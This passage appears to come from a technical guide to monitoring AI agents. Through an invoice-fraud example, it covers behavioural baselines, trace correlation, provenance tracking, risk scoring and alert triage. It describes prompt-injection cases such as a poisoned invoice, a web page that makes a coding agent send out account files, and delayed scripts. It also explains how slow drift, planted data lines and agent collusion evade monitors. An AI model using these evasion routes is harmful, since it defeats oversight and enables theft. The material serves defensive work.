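| Day | Updates | Added to the sum | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 22 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 26 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 28 | 6 | 20 |
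| 7 | 23 | 1 | 21 |
| 8 | 27 | 5 | 26 (alarm) |

A daily limit of three standard deviations, or about 33 updates, would have caught none of these days. With these settings, false alarms should occur roughly once a year if updates are random. A greater height would make false alarms rarer but delay real ones. To detect a fall, the company needs a second sum that adds *mean − slack − x(t)*.

The method works only if the mean stays fixed while the sum grows. If the company recalculated the mean from the latest week, it would soon be about 25. Another day with 25 updates would then subtract 2 from the sum instead of adding 3, and the alarm might never go off.

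### How slow growth contaminates a baseline

Suppose a thief is using the invoice agent to steal payment records. The agent normally exports 1,000 records a day, and the thief increases this by 3% each day. The company's monitoring raises an alert when a day's exports exceed the previous week's daily mean by 20%.

| Day | Records exported | Above previous week's mean | Above the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
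| 7 | 1,230 | 12% | 23% |
| 30 | 2,427 | 12% | 143% |
| 60 | 5,892 | 12% | 489% |

The alert never fires because the stolen records raise the mean almost as fast as they raise the daily total. A fixed reference of 1,000 would trigger the alert on day 7. By day 60, exports are 5.9 times their original level.

*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index of agent stability that includes a chi-squared test of tool use across sliding windows. That test could miss the same kind of growth if it compared each window only with the one before. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) instead compares an agent with a fixed snapshot from the time of its approval. In its 300-step simulation, the agent's mix of tools drifted but it never took a forbidden action, so a monitor that only enforced rules would have detected nothing.

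AWS recommends weekly rolling windows for agents under active development, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. The choice involves a trade-off. The table assumes a limit of 20% above the window's mean and no random variation:

| Rolling window | Alerts after a legitimate 50% jump | Steady growth that never triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4 days | up to about 4.7% a day |
| 30 days | 15 days | up to about 1.2% a day |
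| 90 days | 45 days | up to about 0.4% a day |

AWS's weekly window would suit a team that changes its agent often, but it is poor at detecting theft that grows slowly. The monthly window would catch growth of 3% a day.

Sharif requires companies to keep two baselines and compare the agent with both. He recommends a rolling window of 24 hours and a long-term reference of 90 days. A difference between the two is itself a warning sign:

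| Compared with the last 24 hours | Compared with the last 90 days | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | No visible change |
| Unusual | Unusual | A sudden attack, fault or release |
| Normal | Unusual | Slow growth, or a change made some days ago |
| Unusual | Normal | A return to familiar work, such as the month-end rush |

The thief's exports would fall in the third row from day 7. The short window is still useful because after a legitimate jump it adapts within a day and can again detect sudden changes. The invoice company would also need to allow for the day of the week, or every Monday would look unusual compared with Sunday.

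Even the 90-day reference can miss gradual change if it moves forward each day. A thief who increased exports by 0.4% a day would stay below the 20% limit and still more than quadruple them in a year. I would add a reference that changes only when a person approves the new one. Sharif also suggests comparison with a peer group, which helps unless the peers are drifting for the same reason. His draft reports no tests of these rules.

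### Starting again after an update

A rolling baseline can take weeks to adjust to a new backbone model, so a company may prefer to build a new baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that the company suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and recent production data, and run a new set of validation tests. The agent returns to work only if it passes. They allow no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers.

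For the highest tier, the new baseline needs at least 500 test runs, and people must review at least 10% of them. Reviewing 50 invoice sessions at one minute each would take 50 minutes. Suspending the agent could be more disruptive, because 10,000 sessions a day would have to wait or go to staff.

If the provider still offers the old model, the company could send 5% of the invoices to the new one. That would produce 500 real sessions in a day, and because both models would handle the same day's mail, a change in workload could not explain a difference between them. The rule against changing bank details without a phone call should stay in force throughout, since it doesn't depend on any baseline.

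### Calibrating the alarm in *Recursive Governance*

Narayanan and Nagaraj apply their framework to the model's written reasoning instead of its tool calls. A separate model turns the reasoning from each run into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They average the vectors from the validation runs to form a baseline, then measure its distance from the average vector of the latest 100 production runs. Since written reasoning can be misleading, they treat a large shift as a reason for review, not proof of a fault.

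They set the alarm threshold with a matched bootstrap. For an agent in the highest tier, they:

1. draw 500 runs at random from the validation set, allowing repeats, and average them
2. draw another 100 in the same way and average those
3. record the distance between the two averages
4. repeat this 1,000 times and set the threshold at the distance that 95% of the results fall below

All the runs come from the same validation set, so these distances show how much the measure varies when nothing has changed. The sample sizes match those in live monitoring.

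Comparing two halves of the 500 validation runs, a common shortcut, underestimates the normal distance in live monitoring, because an average of 250 runs is steadier than an average of 100. The noise in the distance is roughly proportional to the sum of 1/sample size for the two groups, which is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves but 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in live monitoring. Normal distances in live monitoring are therefore about 1.5 times those between the halves. In the simulation, the half-split method flagged normal agents in the highest tier roughly 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

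The error reverses for agents with few validation runs. The lowest tier has only 50 runs, so each half contains 25 and the threshold is too loose. For one drifting agent, the threshold was 0.126, compared with about 0.052 under the matched method. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), a simulation of financial markets, similarly sets its noise threshold by splitting 50 samples into halves of 25 but then compares full sets of 50, so the threshold is probably about twice as high as it should be.

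With the matched method, Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor classified all 17 simulated agents correctly. The ten normal agents stayed below their thresholds, and the seven that the researchers had altered scored 3.3 to 8.3 times theirs. Any agent that scores above 1.5 times its threshold goes offline, and one that exceeds its threshold by less goes to human review.

This is good evidence that sample sizes should match, but weak evidence that the monitor would work on real agents. The simulation used randomly generated vectors and no language model. It tested only one shift, a large one, so the results don't show whether the monitor can detect a small one. Ten normal agents are also too few to measure the false alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged a quarter of normal agents would still flag none of the ten about 6% of the time. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real sessions may vary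 more than the validation set, which would make the threshold too tight. An attacker who knew the baseline could also keep the agent's written reasoning close to it.

### Tool servers that change after approval

An agent's tools can change even if the agent does not. In a rug pull, the operator of an MCP server offers harmless tools until users trust them, then replaces them with malicious ones. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the first five calls to a server as its baseline. After every three further calls, a language model compares the server's recent behaviour with that baseline and scores the drift from 1 to 5. The agent rejects the server if the score is 4 or more.

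The model's instructions state that a change alone is not malicious. The model should give a high score only if the server's behaviour conflicts with the tool descriptions or has risky side effects, such as reading a sensitive file. A weather service that adds a forecast tool should therefore pass.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 16 rug pulls in which the server switched at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. None of the six models stopped any of the attacks without MCPShield, but with it they stopped an average of 79% to 98%, depending on the model. The comparison with earlier behaviour contributed only 1 to 27 percentage points of this. Trial calls before first use and monitoring during each call caught most of the rest.

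The MCPShield paper says that the system avoids false positives, but the results are mixed. MCPShield wrongly rejected an average of 2% of harmless servers with GPT-4o mini and 29% with Qwen3-235B. Most of the reported percentages are multiples of one-seventeenth, which suggests that the tests included only about 17 harmless servers.

Five calls are also very few for a baseline. If the invoice company's supplier register ran behind such a server, the first five calls might all be lookups. The server's first legitimate update would then look new, and the language model would have to judge it from the tool's description alone.

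## Linking events across components

Even an up-to-date baseline covers only one agent's behaviour. The facts that revealed the poisoned invoice came from the mail log, the supplier register and the company's record of phone calls. Most of the work in event correlation is finding out which records belong together.

### From separate logs to one case

Three of the invoice company's systems record the theft like this:

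| System | Original record | Same record in a common format |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | 09:14:02 local time, message 7f31 | 07:14:02 UTC, message 7f31 |
| Agent's framework | 1791184451, session A-88, supplier S-218 | 07:14:11 UTC, session A-88, supplier 218 |
| Supplier register | 07:14:15 UTC, user svc-invoice, vendor 218 | 07:14:15 UTC, agent invoice-01, supplier 218 |

The first step is to normalise the records, which means giving them the same field names, time zone and identifier format. Iqbal (2025), in *Security Event Framework for AI Systems*, proposes common fields for this, including identifiers for the session, the parent event and the chain of agents, and each event's position in its session. He designed them to work alongside the event formats that security information and event management (SIEM) products already read. The proposal is an Internet-Draft by an employee of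 the security vendor Zscaler, and it expired in June 2026, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a standard.

The next step is to align the clocks. The framework sent the update at 07:14:11.0 and received the response at 07:14:11.4, so the register must have made the edit between those times. But the register recorded it at 07:14:15.2, so its clock is between 3.8 and 4.2 seconds fast. Without a correction, a payment filed two seconds after the edit would seem to come before it, and a rule that matches a change followed by a payment would miss the theft. Records can also arrive late. If a clerk logs phone calls only at the end of the day, a rule that checks for a call within seconds will raise many false alarms.

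The company can then join records that share an identifier. The message number links the mail log to the agent's `fetch_message` call, and the session identifier links that call to the edit and the payment. The four thefts happened in separate sessions, but the keyed hash of the account number links them.

Finally, the company groups the records. Each way of grouping has its own blind spot:

| Group by | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
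|---|---|---|
| Session | An attachment, a bank change and a payment in sequence | A change in one session and the payment in another |
| Identity | One clerk behind six suspicious edits in a month | A thief who uses several people's accounts |
| Data item | Four suppliers that suddenly share a bank account | A thief who opens a new account for each theft |
| Time window | Four bank changes within an hour | A thief who waits a day between changes |

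Iqbal gives an example of activity that grouping events by session would miss. An agent retrieves a customer list on Monday and financial data on Tuesday, then combines them on Wednesday. Each request looks harmless, but the combined analysis may reveal confidential information. To notice the pattern, the company would have to group events by agent or user over several days.

### How trace context passes between agents and tools

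Trace context makes joining much easier, because each component passes on the identifiers as it works. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, uses the web standard for this, a field called `traceparent`. An example looks like this:

```
traceparent: 00-3f9a1c5e7b2d4806a1e3c5d7f9b0246c-8c2e4a6f1b3d5079-01
```

The four parts are the version of the format, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the trace. When the invoice agent updates a supplier, the context travels in three steps:

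1. The agent's software opens a span for the tool call and puts the trace and span identifiers in the request.
2. The register's software reads them, opens its own span in the same trace, and records the agent's span as the parent.
3. If the register calls another service, it sends the same trace identifier with its own span identifier.

Agents that exchange messages can do the same. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can add the context to a message when one agent sends it, restore the context when another agent receives the message, and record how the send and receive events are related.

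The context is often lost at queues. Suppose the payment system puts requests in a queue, and a separate program collects them later. *Backstitch* (2026) explains that this program starts without the context unless the queued message carries it, and that its next call to another service may begin a new trace. That trace looks the same as one that legitimately starts there. The invoice company could find such breaks by checking that every payment can be traced back to a session. A payment that can't may have lost its context, or someone may have filed it without the agent.

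Copying the context across every hand-off can attribute actions to the wrong session. If the payment system pays thousands of requests in one nightly batch, the batch has no single parent session, and choosing one would attribute every payment to an arbitrary session. The company can instead record a link from the batch to each session.

The trace also doesn't show whose authority the agents are acting on. One delegation can produce several traces, and one trace can contain work for several delegations, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* records separate identifiers for the delegation and the trace. For example, if a clerk asks an assistant to handle a supplier's invoices for a month, the work may produce hundreds of traces under one delegation. To keep sensitive data out of the context, the design passes only identifiers that point to protected records.

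Even an unbroken trace covers only software that creates spans. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that a span may record a tool's declared action without establishing that the action took effect, while an operating-system monitor may record an effect that has no span context. The company then has to match the records by time and content. Matching an edit by time alone leaves about seven candidate invoice sessions, but the supplier number will usually narrow them to one. The company should mark such a link as inferred, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake it for one based on a shared identifier.

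### A rule that needs three events

Suppose the company widens the invoice agent's job to include suppliers' queries and changes of bank details, which staff used to handle. It still runs 10,000 sessions a day:

- **5%, or 500,** open an outside attachment, meaning one from a sender who isn't in the supplier register.
- **0.5%, or 50,** change a supplier's bank details.
- **60%, or 6,000,** file a payment request.

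A sequence rule raises an alert when certain events occur in a certain order. This one looks for all three in the same session:

```
when a session files payment P:
    find a change C to the bank details of P.supplier, earlier in the session
    find an outside attachment A, earlier than C
    if both exist:
        send one alert containing A, C and P
```

Separate alerts on outside attachments and changed bank details would produce 550 alerts a day. If the three events were independent, all of them would occur together by chance in only 1.5 sessions a day:

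10,000 × 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.6 = 1.5

But suppliers do announce new bank details by mail, and the letter may come from an accountant or parent company that isn't in the register. If 40% of the changes come that way, the count is eight times higher:

50 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12

Multiplying the separate rates fails because a session that changes bank details is far more likely than usual to contain an outside attachment. Even 12 is an estimate, based on the assumption that these sessions file payments as often as others do. If all of them filed payments, there would be 20 alerts a day. The company should instead count how often the whole combination occurred in past sessions.

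Adding a condition to the rule helps only if few of the innocent sessions that meet the existing conditions also meet the new one. If staff record the required phone call for 95% of genuine changes, adding "no call recorded" cuts the 12 alerts a day to 0.6, and the rule still flags the theft. This calculation also assumes independence, here between missing call records and the other conditions. If staff tend to skip the call when an accountant's letter looks official, there will be more false alarms.

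Each condition also gives a thief another way to avoid the rule, such as changing the account in one session and sending an invoice the next day. The company could catch this by looking for payments to the same supplier over the next 30 days. But most suppliers with new bank details will receive a payment in that time, so the daily count before checking for a call would rise from 12 to nearly 20.

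### Checking written policies over several events

Companies have already written down many such rules. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a language for turning them into checks on an agent's tool calls. For example, `G(search → F cite)` means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. `G` stands for "always" and `F` for "eventually".

A program can check the phone-call rule live, because the call either has or hasn't happened by the time the agent tries to change the account. It can't do this for a rule that requires a confirmation letter after every change, since the letter may still come. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules after the session ends. The invoice company would need a deadline instead, perhaps three days, because staff might send the letter long after the session.

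In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules and tested them on recorded sessions. Each rule required approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money. On AgentDojo sessions driven by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In 52.4% of the attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually only one call earlier.

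These results provide little evidence about the value of checking sequences, because the AgentDojo records contain no approvals. Each run has only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done the same. Approvals are not inherently hard to record, however. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 52.5% of 1,980 sessions include the user's permission before the agent changes anything.

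Another of their rules, similar to the bank-details case, flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless runs, so false alarms fell from 11 to 6. Across all the models, the rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs.

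An attacker could defeat the rule by planting one line that looked like an entry in the account data. This made the payee seem known in 94% of the 403 attacks the rule had caught. The researchers then accepted a payee only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same.

That repair would not be enough for the invoice company, because a genuine lookup will return the thief's account number once it is in the supplier register. Kekatos and colleagues also propose requiring that the payee was known before the session began, that approval covers the exact payee and amount, and that any new payee is explicitly confirmed. Together these would address the problem, but the first alone would fail the next day, when the thief's account would already be in the register. The researchers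 couldn't test the conditions because the recorded sessions lacked the necessary fields.

The datasets also had no timestamps, so the researchers tested timed policies on logs they had written themselves. With a 24-hour limit on consent, for example, their monitor allowed an export 12 hours after the user agreed and flagged the same export after 48 hours. These tests show the monitor can apply such a rule, but they don't measure how often it would catch a real attack.

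### Following data through a provenance graph

A sequence rule can establish that an attachment came before a bank change, but not that the new account number came from the attachment. A provenance graph can, because it shows which data or event led to which later action. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) uses nodes for trusted user instructions, tool responses, the agent's decisions, and intermediate results. For the poisoned invoice, part of the graph would be:

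```
attachment text             tool response, untrusted
  → new account number      intermediate result, copied from the attachment
  → update_supplier         decision to change supplier 218's account
  → register's response     tool response
  → file_payment_request    decision to pay supplier 218
```

A monitor can search this graph for paths from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. The simplest version flags every session that contains both, but this is useless for the invoice agent, which reads a supplier's attachment before nearly every payment. The monitor has to determine whether the attachment influenced the payment.

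One way to link events across components is to record the source of every argument. *Agent-Sentry* asks the model to report where each value came from, then checks the report against the text of earlier tool responses. If the model reports that an account number came from the user, but the same number appears in an untrusted email, the mismatch is evidence of an attack.

A payment can be illegitimate even when its details come from the correct source. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, a new account number from that file may be what the user wanted. For such cases, *Agent-Sentry* uses a second language model to judge whether the value came from ordinary content or from a passage containing instructions. On 5,380 recorded sessions, the best version of the whole system allowed 96.4% of harmless sessions and blocked 96.8% of successful attacks, averaged across seven agents. According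 to the paper, the judge won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice that simply lists the attacker's account as the one to pay.

Text can also influence an action without supplying any of its arguments. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint, which audits finished sessions for three kinds of influence:

- **Content:** text from the source appears in the action, perhaps in different words. NeuroTaint looks for a unique marker it added to the source, shared strings of characters, and similar meaning.
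- **Control:** the source changes which action the agent takes, but none of its text appears in the arguments. NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action.
- **Memory:** the agent stores the text in one session and uses it in another. NeuroTaint stores the source's label with the memory and restores it when the agent reads the memory again.

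The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they wrote, half of which contained real influence. It found 187 of the 200 real links and reported 16 false ones, a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. A comparison system that relied mainly on whether a path existed from source to action found 108 of the real links and reported 106 false ones.

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved text that had been paraphrased repeatedly or had passed through memory. In the other three, the source changed the agent's choice of action but left little trace in the action's arguments. Most of the false links came from actions on the same topic as the source, or from facts the model already knew. An invoice company's documents nearly all concern payments, so similar meaning could be weak evidence of a link there. An exact match on an account number would be much stronger evidence.

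*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that tracking where arguments come from can reveal an untrusted value but may also miss a trusted value that the agent misread. If the agent reads the price of one item as the total of an invoice, the graph will correctly show that the number came from the invoice but won't show that the agent misread it.

### Adding up risk scores

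Some attacks consist of events that follow no fixed order and are each too weak a sign to justify an alert. A monitor can give each event points, add up the points for each agent, user or bank account, and raise an alert when a total passes a threshold.

One way to choose the points is to compare how often an event occurs in bad and good sessions. Suppose outside attachments occur in 80% of thefts and 5% of good sessions. They are 16 times as common in thefts, and since 16 is 2⁴, they get 4 points. If bank changes occur in 64% of thefts and 0.5% of good sessions, they are 128 times as common, or 2⁷, and get 7 points. A session with both has 11 points.

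That total is too high for the same reason the earlier estimate of 1.5 alerts was too low. Among good sessions that change bank details, 40% also have an outside attachment. If the figure for thefts is still 80%, the attachment is only twice as common in thefts and should add 1 point, for a total of 8. Each point doubles the strength of the evidence, so the simple sum overstates it by a factor of eight.

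Counting one event several times causes a similar error. The framework, the gateway and the register may all report the same bank change, which would turn 7 points into 21. The company should use the trace identifier to merge the reports before it adds the points.

If the monitor adds up points by agent, a busy agent can outscore a riskier one. The invoice agent would gain 2,000 points a day just from opening 500 outside attachments, while an agent with 20 sessions a day could be far riskier and never get near that total. For a busy agent, the company can instead add up the points for each session, supplier or bank account.

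Most totals also need to fade, or every long-lived agent would eventually trigger an alert. Suppose points lose half their value each week, the threshold is 20 points, and a thief changes one supplier's bank details each week. If the monitor adds up only the 7 points from each change, the total can never exceed 14:

7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14

If the points took four weeks to lose half their value, the fourth change would bring the total to about 22 and trigger an alert. But the points from innocent events would last longer too, so the company would get more false alarms.

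### Joining model traffic to the operating system

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, published in August 2025, to link a model's output to later actions on the same computer. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that can safely run small monitoring programs inside the operating system. AgentSight reads the text sent to and from the model just before encryption or just after decryption, so the agent's code doesn't need to change. It also records when the agent and its child processes start programs, open files or connect to other machines.

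AgentSight links the two kinds of record in three ways:

- **Process lineage:** if the agent starts a shell and the shell starts another program, the chain leads back to the agent.
- **Time:** the action follows a model response within a short window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, command or web address in the response also appears in the action.

A second language model then reads the linked events and looks for security risks or other problems.

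The researchers measured the slowdown from monitoring by timing Claude Code, a coding agent, with and without AgentSight. Monitoring added 3.4% to the time needed to understand a repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling a program, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer version of Claude Code and similar tasks on another machine, and found slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The agreement is encouraging, but each study used only three tasks and three to five runs per setting.

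Zheng and colleagues give three case studies:

1. A coding agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack.
2. A research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. The second model traced the loop to a tool error that the agent had failed to learn from.
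3. Six coding agents worked on the same repository and delayed one another by locking files. The links between their processes showed where they were waiting.

These cases show what AgentSight can do, but they don't measure how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. The first case may also be easier to detect than most, since the agent sent out the file while the monitor was running.

Delayed actions are harder to trace. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that schedules a malicious script to run an hour later. By then the agent has exited, and the system's scheduler starts the script, so neither process lineage nor a 500-millisecond correlation window links it to the agent. Their tool, AgentLoupe, attaches a label to every file or network connection that the agent writes to. When another program opens or runs the file, that program receives the label, which identifies the original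 exchange with the model.

AgentLoupe traced the script to its source, and also traced the source of an instruction that one session had hidden in a file for another to read. It increased running time by 4.5% to 8%. The researchers claim that AgentSight would miss both cases, which is plausible given AgentSight's design, but they list a direct comparison as future work.

### What only a view across agents shows

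Monitoring each agent separately can miss problems that arise between agents. Suppose the company uses one agent to read invoices, the invoice agent to check them and a third agent to pay them. The first agent misreads a supplier number and passes it on. The other two do what they were asked, so their behaviour looks normal. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors in extracting arguments can compound like this because each agent assumes the previous one was correct. If each of five agents introduces an error in 2% of cases, about 10% of the results will contain one. A monitor that joins the agents' records can compare the supplier number in the last tool call with the one on the original invoice.

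Nguyen and colleagues describe a workflow in which one agent's screen shows three tools and another's shows four, while the full sequence contains eleven. A person who approves the work on either screen doesn't know what the whole workflow will do.

Failures can also multiply as they spread. If the supplier register stops responding and each of three agents in a chain tries a failed request three times, the register receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one task, though no agent has tried any single request more than three times. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends recording error rates for each pair of agents, which would help the company find where the failures began. It also recommends baselines for how often agents exchange messages, how quickly they respond and which agents contact one another. An invoice agent that starts sending messages to the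 payroll agent would be worth checking even if every message succeeded.

Many agents may also act alike. Suppose 50 agents each make an unusual export about once in 100 days. An export by a single agent means little. If the agents acted independently, five or more would make one on the same day only about once in 19 years. But agents often share a backbone model, instructions and a calendar, so a model update or the end of a quarter could easily affect them all at once. Five unusual exports on the same day are therefore a good reason to look for a common cause, which may be harmless.

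*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests adapting the methods regulators use to detect price-fixing. In electricity markets, for example, regulators screen bids for signs such as unusually similar prices, then audit the suspicious cases. A similar screen could detect AI agents that always raise their prices together, even if each price looks reasonable on its own.

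Similar behaviour doesn't prove that agents are colluding, and telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation depends on context. Idowu and colleagues also point out that an owner can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. If the owner gives every copy a new identity, a pattern that took months to build up can suddenly disappear from the records.

### Missing records and false links

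Correlation depends on identifiers, and many records don't have them. Matching by time can fill some gaps, but the result depends on the length of the window. The invoice agent receives about seven messages a minute, so a ten-minute window would link each change of bank details to about 70 messages, nearly all of them unrelated. A ten-second window would contain one or two, but it would miss the right message whenever the agent took longer than that to act.

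Encryption hides the contents of network traffic but not all of its metadata. In 28 minutes of one company's traffic, Iqbal identified 57 transactions by an AI code editor without decrypting them, using details such as the addresses it contacted and its bursts of requests. Such metadata can reveal an agent nobody knew about, but not whether it changed a bank account. Tools such as AgentSight can read the contents on a company's own machines if they support the agent's encryption library. They can't follow a request into another company's service, so the first company would need that service to preserve the trace context and share its logs.

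Shared data can also create false links. Four suppliers that switch to the same bank account within an hour may be victims of one thief, or they may have hired the same factoring company, which buys unpaid invoices and collects payment on them. A reviewer should check who owns the account before treating the link as evidence of fraud.

Labels that spread from file to file can cause many more false links. If the poisoned session labels the whole supplier register, every later session that reads the register will inherit the label. Within a day, the monitor could link thousands of unrelated sessions to one bad invoice. Labelling only the changed supplier record would avoid most of these false links. AgentLoupe limits the problem by starting a new label for each independent request to the model and separately recording how the new label connects to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't yet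 measured how many links their tool gets wrong or misses.

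## Turning scores into alerts

The methods described so far give each session a score, but the company still has to decide which sessions a person should review. Harmful sessions are so rare that even a detector with good test results can swamp reviewers with false alarms.

### Why rare harm makes a good detector noisy

Suppose 5 of the invoice agent's 10,000 daily sessions are bad. The company's detector has a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%, the rates of one detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. On an average day:

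- **True alerts:** 5 × 0.927 = 4.6
- **False alerts:** 9,995 × 0.071 = 710
- **Precision:** 4.6 / (4.6 + 710) = 0.65%

About one alert in 154 is real, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 119 hours a day. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all five bad sessions would still have a precision of 0.70%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of roughly 150, to about 0.046%.

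*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument for computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of them would be real.

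Axelsson also cited studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He had no such experiments on security staff, so the exact limit is uncertain, but a system where only 0.65% of alarms are real falls far below any plausible one. The problem has persisted. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security team, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

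A detector's precision depends on how common failures are, so test results can overstate it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed agent runs with a precision of about 97% or more on its test data, where 87% of the runs had failed. With a recall of 63.2% and a false-positive rate of 10%, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless work. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the share of attacks at 2% and changed only how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks, one detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

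A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it applies to calls or sessions. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector that scores individual calls flagged 5.5% of calls in sessions where the agent refused to leak information. The median such session had 23 scored calls. If errors on different calls were independent, about 73% of sessions that long would contain at least one false flag. The invoice agent makes about six tool calls per session, so under the same assumption, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.17% per call to flag only 1% of good sessions.

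### Layered triage

Many systems reduce false alarms by screening every session cheaply and examining only the suspicious ones closely. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, has three layers. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, they are:

1. **Screening.** Statistical tests and small machine-learning models look for outliers across all sessions.
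2. **Reading.** A language model reads the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it.
3. **Inspection of single calls.** The service examines individual tool calls, their parameters and the state of the session.

In an example from Pogorelec, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls `list_inventory` repeatedly until it has fetched the whole catalogue. The session contains no errors or explicit policy violations, but the screening layer flags it because of the number and repetition of the calls, and the language model classifies it as systematic scraping. The alert is rated critical, with a probability of 95%, and includes a recommendation to limit or block the user's access to the tool.

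Google Cloud defines the confidence score as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly, so a score of 95% does not mean the session is 95% likely to be harmful. An employee doing an annual stock count might make the same calls. The company could check the score by reviewing a hundred alerts rated around 95% and counting how many were real anomalies and how many were harmful.

The service works only if the telemetry includes prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Neither Google's overview nor Pogorelec's article reports recall or a false-positive rate, so it is hard to tell how well the layers work. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list no wider release as of 23 November 2026.

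The arithmetic shows why layers are attractive. Suppose the invoice company has a language model read the 714 sessions its detector flags each day. The model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and its errors are independent of the detector's:

| Daily result | Detector alone | Detector, then language model |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| False alerts | 710 | 14 |
| Precision | 0.65% | 23% |
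| Total recall | 92.7% | 83% |
| Review time at 10 minutes each | 119 hours | 3 hours |

Reviewers can now manage the work, but the company catches fewer bad sessions because a person sees a session only if both checks flag it.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because the good sessions that the detector wrongly flags tend to be unusual, such as the merged suppliers' batch, and the language model may wrongly flag them too. If it did so for 10% of them instead of 2%, there would be 71 false alerts a day and precision would fall to 5.6%. The company should therefore measure the model's false-positive rate on sessions that the detector has flagged, not on ordinary ones.

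The language model also can't catch anything the detector missed. For example, a screen based on call counts would never pass on the poisoned invoice. Random checks of the unflagged sessions are a poor safeguard, because a reviewer checking 100 a day would find a missed bad session only about once in 250 days. It would be better to plant test attacks regularly and to send every supplier update straight to the language model, which adds only about 20 sessions a day.

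Some evidence suggests that layers help in practice. *ADR* (2026) describes a two-tier detector in live use at a company, where analysts judged 34% of the alerts they received to be real and malicious. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers, and 49% were false. These figures don't cover attacks that never reached an analyst.

### Setting the threshold by cost

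An alert is worth reviewing if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that it is real, exceeds the cost of the review:

chance that the alert is real > cost of review / loss prevented

If a review costs €10 and catching a theft saves €5,000, any alert with more than a 0.2% chance of being real is worth reviewing. Even the detector alone pays for itself, since reviewing its 714 alerts a day costs €7,140 and prevents about €23,000 in losses.

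This calculation is too optimistic. The company would need about 15 full-time reviewers, and if they see 153 false alarms for every real one, they will probably start closing alerts without reading them. The average also includes weaker alerts, whose chance of being real may be well below 0.2%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alerts a team can handle. A team with time for 30 a day could rank each day's alerts by the chance that they are real multiplied by the possible loss, and review the top 30.

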